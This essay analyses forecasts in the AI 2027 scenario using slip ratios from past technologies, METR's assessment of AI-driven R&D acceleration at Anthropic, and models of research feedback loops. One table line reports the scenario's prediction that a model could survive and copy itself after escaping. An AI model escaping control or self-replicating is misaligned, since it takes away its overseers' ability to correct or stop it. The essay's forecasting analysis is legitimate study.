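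The case for slow adoption also applies to only some of a scenario's predictions. An AI company that builds a superhuman coder can start using it the same day, without persuading a hospital or a regulator, and most of the decisive steps in *AI 2027* happen inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design, so self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence. In a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself.

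### Reasons the comparison may fail

Roadmap authors often help bring about what they predict. Chip makers planned around their own roadmap, whereas *AI 2027* was written by people who build no AI models and would prefer to be wrong. In the post that shortened their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development if AI will surpass the best human researchers in 2027. A correct prediction in their scenario is therefore better evidence of foresight than one in the chip roadmap. But we can't tell from this difference whether the scenario's dates are too early or too late. Contributors to the solar-cell survey had no common plan to enforce, and they erred in both directions.

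AI companies also have no common plan, so suppliers of power or chips may not be ready when the companies need them. But rivalry helped shorten chip generations from three years to two and sped up the public project to sequence the human genome, so past races give little reason to expect delay.

Developers can revise software in weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. How much this speeds up progress depends on how quickly they can test each version. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions and the new data improved the software, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round safe before expanding the next. Writing code is closer to chess, since a computer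 can check much of the result immediately, while getting an army to rely on an AI is closer to driving.

AI may also speed up its own development. If this effect is strong enough, slip ratios from technologies that lacked it could be of little use.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to the end of October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

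The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

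The result depends on the method and the models included. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. If part of the rise was a jump, extending the full factor of 1.9 into 2027 would give dates that are too early.

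METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. A new method, for example, can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

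METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that matters a great deal for any forecast but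 that the public can't verify.

Some details of the process are relevant to that trust. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This agreement adds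 only limited support because METR and Anthropic worked from the same company's data.

### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the scenario reaches a similar speed-up around April 2027.

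The five-month lead is as uncertain as the figures used to calculate it. If the total speed-up were 1.3, AI's part of it would raise the pace to only 1.24, and the lead would probably disappear. If the total were 3, AI's part would raise the pace to 2.6. The calculation also combines two different periods, since the 80% describes the current acceleration and the 1.9 is an average over a year in which other causes mattered more at the start.

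A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' output. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each used to contribute half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of their product:

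research output ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling the output therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Working faster also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether the speed-up will keep growing by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The assessment made Davidson much more confident in the first stage and somewhat more confident in the other two. Progress doubled without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that extra labour is nearly worthless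 without such growth. But a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later, and Davidson thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The February date came from their existing model, after they kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate for November 2026. Very few did, so the earliest date relies on atypical simulations from a model that had just made a poor prediction. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps gave mid-2028.

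### Feedback in older technologies

The nearest precedent is chip design. Engineers used each generation of computers to lay out and simulate the next, and nobody could have designed a chip with millions of transistors by hand. But faster computers helped much less with the other things a new chip needed, such as stronger insulators, a new light source and a factory.

A feedback loop matters more when it speeds up a larger share of the work. In a model like Cotra's, a tenfold gain in an input with a weight of one half makes progress 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). With a weight of one tenth, the same gain makes progress only 1.26 times as fast (10^0.1). Nobody has measured the weight for chip design, but chip generations shortened only from three years to two and later lengthened again, so any loop there seems to have been either weak or outweighed by other limits.

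Solar power had a market feedback loop in which cheaper panels increased sales, and larger factories then made panels cheaper still. The International Energy Agency expected growth to slow sharply, and its goals were far too low. This is a good reason not to adjust every AI forecast towards a later date. But solar capacity grew at a fairly steady or declining percentage rate, while the AI scenario depends on a growth rate that keeps rising.

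So the record contains no slip ratio for a technology that strongly speeds up its own development. A reader can widen the range of dates to allow for this, but can't estimate the size of the effect from the record.

### Different classes, different dates

In *AI 2027*, the leading company starts using superhuman coders widely in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. The table shows those 23 months multiplied by slip ratios from earlier cases.

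| Case | Slip ratio | Date for superhuman coders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar capacity of 210 gigawatts | 0.5 | March 2026 |
| Chip half-pitch, 1994 edition | 0.7 | August 2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s own first-year pace | 1.54 | March 2028 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 2.3 | September 2029 |
| Heat-assisted disks | 3 | January 2031 |
| Kahneman's curriculum | 3.2–5.3 | 2031–2035 |

The first two dates have passed without the milestone. FutureSearch's revised date of 2031 matches the date from the disk case, though its forecasters reached it by a different method. Almost any date has a precedent, so a single hand-picked case is weak evidence.

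A better method is to weight several classes by how closely each resembles the new milestone, then average the chances they imply. Averaging the dates instead can mislead. For example, the midpoint between solar power's March 2026 and the disks' January 2031 is August 2028, which neither case supports.

The weights should also change with the evidence. Suppose a reader starts with three classes, each weighted one third. The chances below are invented, and the last column is calculated from the others.

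| Class | Reached by December 2026 | Reached by end of 2028 | Weight after December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extensions of a measured trend | 55% | 95% | 21% |
| New abilities in software | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| New machines or materials | 2% | 30% | 46% |

At publication, this reader would have given the milestone a 62% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the average of the three figures. It has not arrived by December 2026. The trend class gave that outcome a 45% chance, the software class 70% and the machine class 98%, so the weights shift in those proportions. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is now

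(40 + 30 + 28) / (45 + 70 + 98) = 46%

where the numbers on top are each class's remaining chance of arrival in 2027 or 2028.

METR's assessment is evidence in the other direction. If the reader thinks its findings are twice as likely when the trend class is the right one, that class's figures count double and the answer rises to 53%. The initial weights matter more than either update. Someone who began with 80% on new machines and 10% on each of the other classes would be at about 35%, even after counting METR's findings the same way.

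### Reading a few months of *AI 2027*

A reader can also sort a scenario's lines by type and correct each type separately. Most of the lines below come from the part of *AI 2027* that covers the end of 2026 to May 2027, and FutureSearch quotes several of them. The Defense Department line comes earlier.

| Line in the story | Type | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year by end of 2026 | Measured trend | None; already exceeded |
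| Coding time horizon of about 120 hours by end of 2026 | Trend that steepens | Later by 16 months or more |
| In January 2027, a model could survive and copy itself if it escaped | New ability in software | Wider range, no clear direction |
| Superhuman coders in wide use at the company, March 2027 | New ability in software, then adoption by its maker | Later, by up to about two years |
| Defense Department expands its contracts, but integration is slow | Adoption | None for the contracts; years for widespread use |
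| China steals the leading model, early 2027 | Political | No change of date; less confidence |
| Company sidelines "AI safety sympathizers", May 2027 | Political | No change of date; less confidence |

The best starting point for forecasting a measured trend is to extrapolate it. Simple extrapolations of technology costs had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, while people who expected solar growth to fade did much worse. The reader should keep the extrapolated date as the central estimate and widen the range around it, unless the trend is approaching a known limit, as processor clock speeds were.

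The coding time horizon needs a correction because it was on track to reach only about a twentieth of the scenario's figure by the end of 2026. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. Closing a 20-fold gap at that rate takes log₁₀(20) = 1.3 years, so the milestone would come around April 2028, a slip ratio of about 1.7. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. At the pre-2024 rate of threefold a year, closing the gap would take 2.7 years, until autumn 2029.

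New achievements that needed a new material, machine or large plant typically took two to three times as long as planned. Slip ratios for new software abilities vary much more, from about 0.06 for solving a major open mathematics problem to 3.4 for good machine translation. In *AI 2027*, a model becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a by-product of learning to code, and FutureSearch finds a close match in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The record therefore gives no reason to double or triple the predicted time for every new ability.

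A superhuman coder is a harder case because it has to do everything that the best engineers do, so it can't arrive until its weakest skill reaches that level. A slip ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable, which gives a date between March 2027 and early 2029, with a substantial chance of a later one. METR's findings support the earlier part of that range.

Adoption forecasts should account for how much the user has to rebuild. Solar manufacturers quickly adopted a cell that took two extra production steps, but few bought the new factory that a rival design required. An AI company can start using its own coding model almost at once. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but the military still has to reorganise to use the technology. The scenario already allows for slow integration there, so its military predictions need no further delay. Its predictions about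 whole industries probably need several more years, though estimates based on electrification and AI revenue differ too much to justify a single multiplier.

Forecasts of political events have a poor record, and their errors run in no consistent direction. American limits on chip exports, for example, came two years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected in 2021. In the story's May 2027 line, a company sidelines individual employees, but in February 2026 the government tried to exclude a whole company from federal work over its safety limits. The real event resembles the story's theme but differs in date, target and method. A reader can treat such lines as examples of what might happen and give little weight to their details.

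Corrections to linked predictions also need care. If superhuman coders arrive in early 2029, every step that depends on them is delayed by about two years. Adding that delay and then multiplying the whole time since publication by a slip ratio would count the delay twice. The political predictions needn't be delayed too, because governments can respond to models that already exist, as the Pentagon did in 2026.
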